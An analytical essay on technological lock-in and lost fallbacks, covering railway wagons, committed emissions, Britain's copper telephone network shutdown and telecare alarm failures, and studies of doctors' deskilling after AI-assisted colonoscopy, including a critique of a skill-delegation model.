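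The collieries owned many of the wagons, and the law required the railways to carry these old wagons or pay heavy compensation. The railways would have saved little from new wagons until most of the old ones were gone. The old wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries.

Whether this was a third-degree error depends on how much it would have cost to change the law earlier, which Scott did not estimate. But the railways lacked effective control over part of their own service, because none of them could order the wagons off its tracks at a price it could afford. Nationalisation gave one owner the power to replace the wagons.

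### Carbon lock-in and committed emissions

In 2000, Gregory Unruh extended the idea to a whole energy system and introduced the term carbon lock-in. He argued that industrial economies had become locked into fossil fuels because their technologies and institutions had developed together. Drivers need roads and filling stations, for instance, while governments build roads, universities train engineers and companies lobby to protect their investments. A better engine alone would not displace this system.

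The strength of such a lock-in is hard to measure, but researchers can estimate one of its consequences, called committed emissions. These are the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release if its owners run it for the rest of its normal life. A 15-year-old coal power station that emits 3 million tonnes a year and would normally last 40 years has committed emissions of 3 × 25 = 75 million tonnes.

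Dan Tong and colleagues made this calculation for the world's energy infrastructure in 2019. They estimated that existing equipment would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that proposed power stations would add 188 billion. The total, 846 billion, was well above the 420 to 580 billion tonnes they thought the world could still emit and keep a 50% to 66% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

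Their estimate for existing equipment ranged from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on how long and how heavily owners used it. Owners can also close a power station early if they accept the loss. "Committed" therefore describes what will happen if nobody intervenes, whether or not anyone could.

### Measuring commitment to automated infrastructure

An equivalent measure for automated infrastructure would estimate how much of a service will depend on machines, and for how long, if people carry on as they are. For each service, researchers would need to know:

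- which systems it uses, and when their contracts and equipment expire
- how much of the normal load the fallback can carry
- how long it would take, and what it would cost, to restore the rest, including training staff
- which other systems would have to change at the same time.

Suppose a region handles 1,000 emergency calls a day and could manage 400 of them by hand. If it needs two years to train enough dispatchers for the other 600, it is committed to handling about 438,000 calls by machine (600 × 365 × 2), even if training starts today. If it trains them but waits for its six-year contract to end, the figure is about 1.3 million. The contract accounts for the difference of about 876,000 calls.

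Much of this information is already in contracts and staff records. It is harder to find out how much load a fallback can carry, because somebody has to test it.

Equipment lifetimes would be less useful here than they are for emissions, because dependence often outlasts the equipment. Puffert notes that the standard railway gauge (the distance between the rails) is still in use, although none of the track or rolling stock from the early nineteenth century is. New track and rolling stock have to be compatible with what is already in use. A region that replaces its dispatch software may likewise need a product that reads the old software's data and connects to the same hospitals.

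### Path dependence in AI's physical infrastructure

Scott Robbins and Aimee van Wynsberghe warned in 2022 that AI was becoming infrastructure and that society might become locked into its environmental harms. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, list path dependence among the mechanisms that could worsen those harms. They cite a McKinsey estimate that worldwide data centre demand could grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts in 2030.

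Schön and colleagues recommend that developers assess these risks before major expansions of infrastructure. If increasing returns apply, this is the right time because the same intervention will achieve less later. But their evidence comes from a literature review and six interviews, and they accept that they cannot tell from the interviews how common such problems are.

Sunk costs can make these commitments last. As Liebowitz and Margolis explain, a firm will keep using old equipment as long as running it costs less than buying and running something new. If a data centre's gas turbines cost 40 a year to run and cleaner power would cost 60 a year in total, the owner keeps the turbines. If buying and running the turbines would have cost 70 a year, the owner might have chosen cleaner power at the outset.

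A commitment to buildings and power supplies is different from dependence on a particular AI system. A town might have to supply a data centre with electricity for decades while its hospital changes AI supplier every few years. Another hospital could depend completely on one supplier whose computers are in another country, and a measure based on data centres alone would miss that dependence.

### Failures, lost skills and collective switching

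Arthur's model supports one of the scenarios' claims well, that early choices can persist without anyone wanting the result. The identity devices in Perpetual Motion could become indispensable without anyone planning it, because each shop that requires one gives people another reason to carry it, and each person who carries one makes it easier for shops to require it. But the model does not include failures, loss of skill or deliberate switching, so it cannot show whether people could stop using the technology.

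Suppose B leads by 20 when a serious fault lowers its payoff by 10 for every new user. Rural regions then prefer A by 4 and urban regions prefer B by 4, exactly as they did at the start, so either technology could again become locked in. If B leads by 100, the same fault doesn't change which technology regions choose, because even rural regions still prefer B by 36. An early failure might therefore free people from a technology that they would keep if an equally bad failure came later.

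Loss of skill would make lock-in happen sooner. Arthur's basic model assumes that a technology doesn't get worse when people stop choosing it, but in practice its instructors retire and its suppliers close. If each new user of one technology also reduced the other's payoff by 0.5, a lead of 4 adopters would cause lock-in instead of a lead of 8, and lock-in would take 16 adopters on average instead of 64.

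Users' ability to switch together counts against the scenarios. In Arthur's model, each user chooses once and separately, but real users can agree to switch or obey an order to do so. Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day in September 1967, a change no driver could safely have made alone.

North America's railways had six widely used gauges by the 1870s. Puffert describes how they soon adopted a common standard as long-distance traffic grew, partly because companies cooperated and some railways combined into larger systems. Spain still has a different gauge from France, and the difference has become more of a nuisance as Spain's trade with the rest of Europe has grown. The Spanish government could order a conversion, but the estimated cost of $5 billion has deterred it.

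## The closure of Britain's copper telephone network

Britain's telephone companies are replacing the public switched telephone network (PSTN), which carries analogue calls over copper wires, with a system that carries calls over broadband. This is a collective switch, like the one Sweden's drivers made in 1967, but it takes years, and the companies plan to shut the old network down at the end. They announced in 2017 that they would remove this fallback, whereas the hypothetical ambulance region lost its last dispatchers through neglect.

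### Power from the exchange

The telephone exchange, the building where a district's lines meet, sends enough electricity down a copper line at low voltage to run a simple corded phone. The phone therefore works during a power cut at home. *UK transition from analogue to digital landlines* (2024), a guide for councils from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), adds that the exchange itself must still have power.

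A digital line has no such supply. The phone plugs into a broadband router, which turns speech into data and runs on mains electricity. When the power fails, the phone stops working unless the household has a battery or a generator.

Many households had already given up the old protection, perhaps without realising it, because the base of a cordless phone needs mains power even on a copper line. According to *Protecting access to emergency organisations when there is a power cut* (2018), guidance from the communications regulator Ofcom, 68% of landline customers had only cordless phones. About 2 million adults lived in homes with a landline and no mobile. Even in those homes, half of customers used a cordless phone, so very roughly a million of these adults had a phone that would work in a power cut. Most other people could use a mobile. About 70% of emergency calls already came over mobile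 networks, according to Ofcom's *Proposed guidance on protecting access to emergency organisations* (2018).

### The timetable and who sets it

The industry first planned to close the network by the end of 2025, then moved the date to 31 January 2027. In early December 2026, Ofcom's *Future of landline calls* still gave that date for BT's network, which also serves customers of many other companies. Openreach, the part of BT that runs the lines, has ruled out another extension, according to TechRadar's *Openreach*.

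Virgin Media O2 and KCOM also have their own networks. Ofcom says they have not yet set closure dates, but UA.News' *UK minister urges operators to protect vulnerable subscribers*, relaying a City A.M. report, says they will close theirs later in 2027.

| Date | Analogue lines still in use |
|---|---|
| 2000 (the peak) | 35.2 million |
| End of 2024 | 6.5 million |
| End of 2025 | 3.6 million |
| Late September 2026 | under 1.5 million |
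| About 1 December 2026 | 1.4 million |

The first three figures come from Lloyd (2026), *Telecoms Modernisation*, a minister's letter to a parliamentary committee. The September figure is from Jackson (2026), *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off*, and the last is from UA.News. Customers gave up an average of about 200,000 lines a month during 2026. At that pace, the remaining 1.4 million lines would take seven months to clear, but in December only two months remained.

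Openreach will offer households that miss the deadline a temporary emergency service, EVAc, which keeps basic calls and, where technically possible, broadband working. Jackson reports that it will cost telephone companies at least £35 a month per line before tax. If a million lines moved to it, the companies would pay Openreach at least £420 million a year. These charges are a poor guide to what the old network costs to run, since Openreach may also want the price to discourage delay.

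The decision to close the network belongs to the companies that run it. *Public switch telephone network (PSTN)*, a government page, describes the networks as privately owned and upgrades as the companies' decision. Ministers have mostly worked through voluntary charters. Ofcom can fine companies that break its rules up to 10% of turnover, according to its *Open letter 999 programme*. A customer who wants to keep a copper line can only complain or change provider, and changing provider does not help if every provider is leaving the same network.

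### Alarms that stopped working

About 2 million people in Britain use telecare, according to DSIT. They typically wear a pendant with a button. When they press it after a fall, a device in the home calls a monitoring centre, where staff can summon help. Many of these devices use the telephone line.

Moving to a digital line can break this link. Some older devices do not signal reliably over a digital line, and even a device that works reliably will lose its connection in a power cut if the router has no battery. The telephone company may also disconnect the old line before anyone has set up a replacement.

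In late 2023, companies reported serious incidents in which alarms had failed. Readly (2024) linked them to power cuts. Ofcom later investigated Virgin Media and found that, between August 2022 and December 2023, the company had failed to identify and record telecare customers properly. It had also disconnected known telecare users who did not respond to its messages about the move. Ofcom (2025) concluded that this had put thousands of vulnerable people at direct risk of harm, because their alarms could not reach the monitoring centres while the lines were off.

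Ofcom fined Virgin Media £23.8 million, reduced by 30% from £34 million because the company admitted its failings and settled. The company later contacted 42,991 telecare customers to help them move, but neither it nor Ofcom has said exactly how many it had cut off, as the BBC's *Virgin Media fined £24m for leaving vulnerable customers 'at risk of harm'* reported. Ofcom's *Investigation into Virgin Media’s compliance with rules relating to vulnerable consumers* (2023) leaves open whether the company broke the separate rule on access to emergency services, because Ofcom chose to concentrate on the company's treatment of vulnerable customers.

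These failures are weak evidence about the quality of digital calls. A person who ignores letters about broadband may be ill, confused or uninterested, and disconnecting people to get their attention was dangerous when their alarms depended on the phone line.

In December 2023, Virgin Media paused its migrations and BT paused those it called "non-voluntary", meaning that customers had not agreed to them. Readly reported that the companies had been told to stop, but Lister, a director at Virgin Media O2, presented the pause as the company's own choice. The companies also signed a government charter on protecting vulnerable customers.

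*Telecoms Modernisation* (2026), a checklist agreed by the companies, contains the current rules for moving people who do not respond. The companies must seek data-sharing agreements with councils and check whether a line has ever called an alarm monitoring centre. They start with the customers least likely to come to harm, such as people who hardly use their landline. If a vulnerable customer's alarm stops working, the company must restore the phone as a priority where it can, which may mean temporarily reconnecting the old line.

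### One hour of battery

Since 2018, Ofcom has expected companies to provide at least one way for customers to reach the emergency services for at least an hour during a power cut at home. This must be free for people who depend on their landline, such as those with no mobile or no reliable signal. Some companies offer batteries that last up to seven hours, and the 2026 checklist commits companies to exceed the one-hour minimum whenever they supply back-up power as part of a supported move. BT also offers customers with additional needs hybrid phones, which can use the mobile network, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom warn BT of possible investigation over troubled UK digital phone switch* (2026).

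A one-hour battery can outlast most power cuts and still leave a household without a phone for most of the time the power is out. Suppose a house has ten cuts over several years. Nine last half an hour, and one, after a storm, lasts 12 hours. The battery keeps the phone working through the nine short cuts, but the phone is dead for 11 of the 16.5 hours without electricity. The long cut may also be when the household most needs help.

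Long power cuts tend to affect whole districts, and the 2025 Iberian blackout shows how far they can spread. A battery in the home cannot power a street cabinet or a mobile mast, as Verizon, an American telephone company, objected in Ofcom's 2018 consultation on its guidance. IBTimes UK's *Rural Residents Fear Landline Switchover Could Cut Off Emergency Calls* reported that Torcuil Crichton, the MP for the Western Isles, later told Parliament that power cuts there often take away phone, internet and mobile signal together. Ofcom's guidance deals with a cut at the customer's premises, so a company can follow it in full and still leave an island unable to call an ambulance.

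### Healthcare, telephones and electricity

The companies' decision about telephones also changed how healthcare depends on electricity. An alarm on a copper line needed a working device, wire and exchange, while one on a digital line also needs a router, power for the router, and someone who knows to install a battery.

DSIT counts more than 300 uses of the old network, including medical equipment, fire alarms, lift alarms, traffic signals and devices that monitor electricity, gas and water. Some remote sensors draw their power from the telephone line and have no other supply nearby. If a device that monitors the electricity network moves to a line that needs mains power, a power cut could stop its reports just when engineers need them, unless it has a battery.

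A telecare alarm with a mobile SIM card does not need a landline, but older models may depend on the 2G or 3G networks. The last British 3G network closed in early 2026, and Lloyd expects the companies to switch off 2G between 2029 and 2033. Parallel Parliament's *Digital Communities PSTN Report*, from a parliamentary group, raises the case of councils and others that have already bought these older models and may have to replace their alarms a second time.

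It can be hard to find out what a line does. DSIT says a council can count its lines from its telephone bills, but cannot learn from the bill or the telephone company what is on the other end. Somebody may have to follow the wire. ITPro's *Openreach issues last-ditch warning over legacy business lines* reports that about 44,000 business services of the kinds that EVAc cannot support were still in use in November 2026, many of them in hospitals, councils and the emergency services. Openreach was worried about old, forgotten lines in plant rooms and cupboards.

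This is the late recognition that the 2006 survey asked experts about, although here the closure forced people to check their lines. The fire and rescue service started six years ahead and found more than 5,000 lines to move, including those its control rooms used for emergency calls. Wiltshire Council had to prepare early because Openreach ran a trial in Salisbury from December 2020, and it asked its emergency planners to assess the risk. Its project manager thought the IT department shouldn't handle telephone lines alone, since lifts, alarms and card machines across the council used them.

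### The value of waiting to learn

Economists have studied when to delay an irreversible step. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner who must choose whether to preserve or develop a natural area. She does not yet know how much either use will be worth, but will know more later. If she floods a valley for a reservoir now, she cannot get the valley back. Preserving it therefore has an extra value, because she can still build the reservoir later, using what she has learned.

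Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in the same year. He showed that a planner who treats the average of each uncertain outcome as certain will choose the irreversible option too often. Both results hold even if the planner doesn't dislike risk, because a planner who cares only about average outcomes should still count the value of learning.

Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value. It is the gain from being able to learn before taking an irreversible step.

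In a two-period example, a company that retires its old telephone network saves 10 in maintenance each period but cannot bring the network back. There is a 10% chance that the new network proves unreliable, in which case having no fallback in the second period costs 150.

- **Retire now.** The saving is 10 + 10 = 20, and the average loss is 0.1 × 150 = 15. The value is 20 − 15 = 5.
- **Wait, then retire only on good news.** The company saves nothing in the first period. It then learns whether the new network is reliable, and 90% of the time it retires the old one and saves 10. The value is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

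Waiting to retire the old network is better than retiring it now by 4, though retiring it now looks worthwhile when compared only with keeping it throughout, 5 against 0.

If the company waited and learned nothing, its best choice in the second period would be to keep the old network, because retiring it would save 10 but lose 15 on average. Waiting would then be worth 0. Learning raises that value to 9, so the quasi-option value is 9, which exceeds the 5 that the company gives up by not retiring the network immediately.

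The answer changes easily:

| What changes | Retire now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 9 | Wait |
| Maintenance costs 15 a period instead of 10 | 15 | 13.5 | Retire now |
| Waiting reveals nothing | 5 | 0 | Retire now |
| Waiting has a 50% chance of exposing an unreliable network | 5 | 2 | Retire now |
| The old network has a 30% chance of failing when needed | 5 | 4.5 | Retire now |
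| Better back-up cuts the loss from 150 to 100 | 10 | 9 | Retire now |

Retiring now becomes the better choice once maintenance costs more than about 13.6 a period. Waiting may also fail to reveal that the new network is unreliable, in which case the company retires the old one by mistake. If waiting reveals the problem with probability q, it is worth 9 − 14(1 − q), where 14 is a 10% chance of a net loss of 140 (a loss of 150 less a saving of 10). Waiting is better than retiring now only if q is above about 71%.

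That condition is hard to meet for telephones. A year of ordinary weather would show whether digital calls connect and whether customers can use the equipment. It would show much less about how phones would work during a two-day power cut in a remote valley, because one might not happen that year.

### An ageing fallback

Keeping the copper network would not guarantee that it worked. Manufacturers have stopped making the spare parts, so engineers repair it with components from sections they have already closed. In 2018, Ofcom warned that the engineering knowledge was becoming scarce too. According to *Moving landlines to digital technologies*, a 2025 government guide, reported incidents on the network rose by 45% in 2024, and there were more than 2,600 major ones in 2024–25. Total Telecom's *BT pushes for accelerated withdrawal from outdated copper landline network* reported that BT now considers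 the network too risky for essential services.

In the example, keeping the old network is no longer worth the wait once its chance of failing in an emergency exceeds about 27%. No published count of incidents gives that probability directly, since a fault in one exchange on a quiet afternoon is different from a fault during a storm. But a rising fault rate and a shrinking stock of parts both increase the probability.

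The Digital Poverty Alliance, a charity that wants the closure delayed until 2030, gives a different account in *DPA backs calls to delay digital landline switchover to 2030*. It says that companies slowed their investment in copper in favour of fibre, which made copper less reliable, and that they now cite the faults as a reason to close it. This resembles the "anticipatory disinvestment" that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The account may well be true, and it is a fair complaint about decisions made years ago, but it doesn't resolve the shortage of spare parts in 2026. Anyone proposing a delay until 2030 has to explain how the network would keep running until then.

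The old network also could not easily take everyone back. Repairs now rely on parts from closed sections, so each move to digital helps keep the remaining copper lines running. The network can just about support 1.4 million lines this way, which makes it a fallback for those customers and perhaps for a few who recently left, but it probably stopped being one for the whole country long ago.

### Learning while the old network still ran

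In the example, a company has to wait in order to learn, whereas Britain's companies learned mainly by moving some customers while the old lines were still available to others. This revealed the alarm failures of 2022 and 2023, which led to the pause, the charter and the checklist. UA.News reports that concern for vulnerable users also led to the later closing date. If the companies had shut every exchange at the outset, they would have found the same failures but had no old lines to reconnect.

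A gradual move can be better than either of the choices in the example. Moving half the customers in the first period might save only 2, because most of the old network's costs remain until it closes. If the move still revealed whether the new network was reliable, the plan would be worth 2 + 9 = 11. This assumes that customers who had moved could return at no cost, which requires keeping their old lines connected for a while.

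The point at which the closure becomes permanent is therefore less clear-cut than a single date suggests. A company can reconnect one household while the exchange still has its equipment. An interim service will let some customers without broadband use their landline as they do today until a digital replacement is ready or until 2030, whichever comes first. But Openreach expects to close thousands of exchanges in the coming years. After that, restoring the old service nationally would mean making equipment that nobody manufactures and finding engineers who understand it, which could not be done within a few years on any ordinary budget.

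Better back-up power would reduce the potential loss. In the example, cutting it from 150 to 100 makes retiring the network immediately worth 10, slightly more than waiting. Longer-lasting batteries, and generators at mobile masts and street cabinets, might help an isolated household more than keeping the failing copper for a few more years. They would have to cost little enough to preserve the gain, and somebody would have to maintain them.

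The company that saves the maintenance money does not bear most of the loss when an alarm fails. If it counted only a fifth of the 150, retiring the network now would be worth 20 − 3 = 17 to it, so it would have no reason to wait for the 9. Fines make companies count more of the harm to their customers, but they can take time. Ofcom fined Virgin Media two years after the company paused its migrations.

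## Skill loss and system failure in hospitals

A hospital can lose a fallback that depends only on its staff's skills and memory, and the staff may not notice. Unlike the closure of the copper telephone network, this loss has no announced date.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how this happens in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

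Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use, especially judging how much to adjust a control and when. An operator who ran a plant by hand for years could move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions. If she has only watched it since, she may now overshoot and have to correct, as a beginner would. Something has usually gone wrong by the time she takes over, so she needs more skill than usual.

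An operator who takes over from an automated system also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An ambulance dispatcher who takes over from failed software doesn't know which crews are on the road or which patients are still waiting, even if she has kept all her skill.

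People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display where little happens. Operators can't check a computer's decisions in real time if it works faster and weighs more information than they can.

Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of 1983 relied on operators who had learned their skills by running plants manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. She suggested letting operators control the process themselves for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Some operators wanted more manual control, and at one plant managers had to be present at night to stop them from switching the process to manual.

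Her paper is an argument supported by earlier studies, and it doesn't measure how quickly anyone's skill declines. Medicine now has some measurements.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers. Detection software can help by marking suspicious tissue on the screen.

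*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors performed without the AI software after they had begun using it. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The date of each examination determined whether the software was on, so the doctors kept doing colonoscopies both with and without it.

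The comparison covered roughly three months before the software arrived and three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
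|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate without the software fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patient differences such as age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

### Other explanations for the fall

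The detection rate with the software on complicates the claim that the doctors lost skill. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that such software raises detection by about 8 points, yet these doctors found slightly fewer adenomas with it than they had before it arrived. Chance could account for that difference, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors got worse and the software offset only part of the loss. If so, earlier trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit, because the doctors working without it had already lost skill.

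The patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The reason for the examination is missing from the records in 37% of the unassisted cases, so the adjustment could not fully account for the change in patients. The time doctors spent inspecting the bowel is also missing, so it is unclear whether busier doctors hurried.

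The fall was also uneven: the rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, which could be chance. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, as they would if those centres' early figures had been unusually good. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and they found cancer in eight examinations, compared with six before.

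Lack of practice is also an unlikely cause. Even without counting the excluded early weeks, the doctors did 648 unassisted examinations in the second period, more than 80% of the number in the first. People with almost three decades of experience probably didn't forget much in that time. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who expect the software's help become less motivated and focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy with detection software. If they are right, the cause is a change of habit, which might reverse much faster than a loss of skill.

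### Later studies

A Norwegian trial tested what happens once the software has gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

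| | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors improved while they had it, but there was no clear evidence that the improvement lasted.

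Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors still had the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether. Doctors might relax when they expect to have the software back soon, and recover their vigilance when they don't. This explanation fits both results, but neither study tested it directly.

The Norwegian trial can't rule out a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change in odds after removal ran from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A 24% fall would have lowered their rate from 28.3% to about 23%. The measure also excludes small polyps, which the Polish study counted if they were adenomas. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

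A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one hospital for three years and found no decline in how well they detected adenomas without software assistance. An editorial in the journal Endoscopy, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring and reported that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even without the software. It also noted that some of the software's developers had worked on the study. Doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

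*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the same journal, disputed the reassurance. It points out that in the Japanese data, doctors found more large adenomas without the software, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The patients in the two groups were well matched but not randomly assigned, so other differences between them might explain part of this. If the letter is right, a doctor's detection rate could hold steady while she missed more of the dangerous growths.

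The evidence that doctors lose skill by relying on AI is thin, though the danger is widely discussed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of such loss. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, which covers the Polish and Norwegian results, calls the research inconsistent.

Doctors have also disagreed about whether such a loss would matter. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who leave part of a task to a machine can use their attention better elsewhere. In their view, this becomes unsafe only when a hospital fails to preserve the skills it would need if the machine were unavailable or wrong. They recommend measuring performance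 separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular work with it switched off. Replying to these and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors said their study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for better trials to test whether the effect is real.

### A model of skill and delegation

In *The enrichment paradox*, Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, used the Polish result in a general model of how people lose abilities to AI. This model is the source of the claim that a society which delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover. Human capability, H, ranges from 0 for none to 1 for full skill, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Both change over time, while the AI's capability, K, is measured on the same scale as H and stays fixed.

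The first equation gives the rate at which skill changes:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning. People learn at a rate α, and only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D). They learn faster when they already have some skill (H) and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). The small number ε, usually 0.01, represents teaching or written instructions, which let people relearn a skill they have lost completely. The second term represents forgetting, which happens at a rate β and increases with delegation.

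The second equation gives the rate at which delegation changes:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

The first term makes people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse, with γ setting how strongly they respond. The second term represents social pressure, where D̄ is the average delegation in the population and δ is the strength of its influence. The factor D(1 − D) keeps delegation between 0 and 1.

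The system can settle where people have full skill and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0) or where they have no skill and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1). The second state is always stable, meaning that a society close to it returns to it after a small disturbance. The first is stable only if K is below 1. A third state, with neither skill nor delegation, is unstable.

For K below 1, a boundary separates the societies that end up skilled from those that end up dependent, and it can lie close to full skill. With K = 0.85 and the model's standard settings (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5), the boundary passes through the point where people have 94% of full skill and delegate 9% of their tasks. If people at that skill level delegate slightly more, the society eventually becomes completely dependent.

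Park, Kim and Han also simulated 100 individuals with random variation, in runs of 200 steps. Average capability at the end of a run was above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. It was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. The researchers put the threshold at about 0.85, where capability falls most steeply as AI improves.

That figure comes from the simulations. In the equations, the skilled state becomes unstable only at K = 1, and below that the outcome depends on where people start. The simulations also have a setting called scope, the share of tasks that AI can do, which doesn't appear in either equation. Park, Kim and Han accept that the threshold is a hypothesis and nobody has observed it.

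They estimate K by dividing AI systems' scores on tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law by human experts' scores. On this measure, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023. But exam scores are poor evidence of how much a particular service depends on a machine, as the case of London's dispatch software showed.

### How far the data support the model

The forgetting rate β comes from one measured decline in each of four fields. If skill falls by a given fraction over a time t, then β = −ln(1 − fraction)/t. The Polish detection rate fell by 21% over about 12 weeks, which makes β about 0.02 a week. This formula can fit any single decline exactly, so the fit is not evidence that skill declines exponentially, as Park, Kim and Han acknowledge.

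The colonoscopy estimate is also based on continuous AI use, but the doctors used AI in 734 of 1,382 examinations (53%). It counts the whole fall as forgetting, even though the doctors had plenty of unassisted practice.

The estimate for pilots relies on a simulator study in which 38% failed tests of their awareness of the flight. The model treats this as a 38% loss of skill, but a failure rate depends on the pass mark. If every pilot's score fell from 75 to 69 and the pass mark was 70, all of them would fail after losing 8% of their score. The estimate for navigation starts from a correlation of −0.68 between satellite navigation use and spatial memory. The model uses a 30% fall in memory, which can't be derived from a correlation alone because a correlation only measures how closely two things move together.

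The largest test of the model uses school mathematics scores from the international PISA survey for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in the 102 scores, apparently with only three adjustable parameters.

The count of three adjustable numbers is too low, because it leaves out the starting level of skill that the equation needs for each country. Park, Kim and Han compare models by BIC, a score that penalises each adjustable number and is better when lower. Their model scores 521, compared with 541 and 547 for two simpler models that count a separate number for each country. Counting the 15 starting levels would add about 69 (15 × ln 102) to their model's score and put it last.

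Internet adoption also rose alongside many other changes in these countries. The average score across the OECD group of mostly rich countries fell by 28 points, 17 of them between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. The survey scores don't show whether pupils with internet access at home still do their own sums.

### How long recovery would take

According to the supplement to *The enrichment paradox*, skill takes about 2,000 time units to rise from zero to H = 0.5 after people stop using AI. This figure appears to come from the expression 1/(αε), which equals 2,000 when α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01.

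The model's own equation gives a much shorter time. With D = 0, it becomes

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H).

Putting everything that contains H on one side and splitting the fraction in two gives

[1/(H + ε) + 1/(1 − H)] dH = α(1 + ε) dt.

Integrating from 0 to H gives the time needed to reach any level of skill:

t = ln[(H + ε)/(ε(1 − H))] / [α(1 + ε)].

For H = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the recovery time is ln(102)/(1.01α), or about 4.6/α. When α is 0.05, that is about 92 time units, less than a twentieth of the published figure.

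The expression 1/(αε) uses the initial speed of learning throughout, but people learn faster once they know something. When H reaches 0.1, they are learning about ten times as fast as at the start.

The paper's simulations agree with the shorter time, with recovery taking 77.8 units when ε is 0.01 and 28.0 when it is 0.25. The formula gives 77.7 and 27.9 if people start with 1% of full skill instead of none, which is probably the starting level used in the simulations.

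Losing teachers and manuals would slow recovery, but by less than 1/(αε) implies. Cutting ε to a tenth multiplies that expression by ten, but adds only about 2.3/α to the recovery time in the exact solution.

These results don't give a recovery time in years, because the standard settings don't correspond to any unit of time. The school data offer one estimate of the learning rate α, 0.013, and put forgetting at 0.004. If these are yearly rates, people who delegated completely for ten years would lose about 4% of their existing skill and could regain it in about eight years. Recovery would take centuries, as claimed, if people had to start from nothing, since they would need about 350 years to reach half of full skill. But the learning rate is implausible for people starting from nothing, since children do so and learn a good deal of mathematics in ten years of school.

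The model contains a lasting trap, mainly in the second equation. At the standard settings, people delegate less only if H is greater than K + D, which is impossible when D is close to 1 because H can't exceed 1. However much skill people regained, they would go on delegating because the AI was good and everyone else used it. In the model, dependence therefore persists chiefly because people keep delegating, and they could recover if someone made them stop.

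A hospital could order its doctors to work without automated assistance for two years if it had enough staff and patients accepted temporarily worse care. The difficulty is therefore not teaching the doctors but whether anyone would give that order, which is a question about effective control.

### Unassisted practice

Park, Kim and Han also simulated rules that make people do a fixed share of tasks without AI. At K = 0.90, capability at the end of the run was:

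| Share of tasks without AI | Capability |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Working without AI one day in five nearly doubles the skill that remains, to 0.305. The simulated people started at about 0.80, and 0.305 is less than a third of full skill, although the paper describes this as preserving the majority of human capability.
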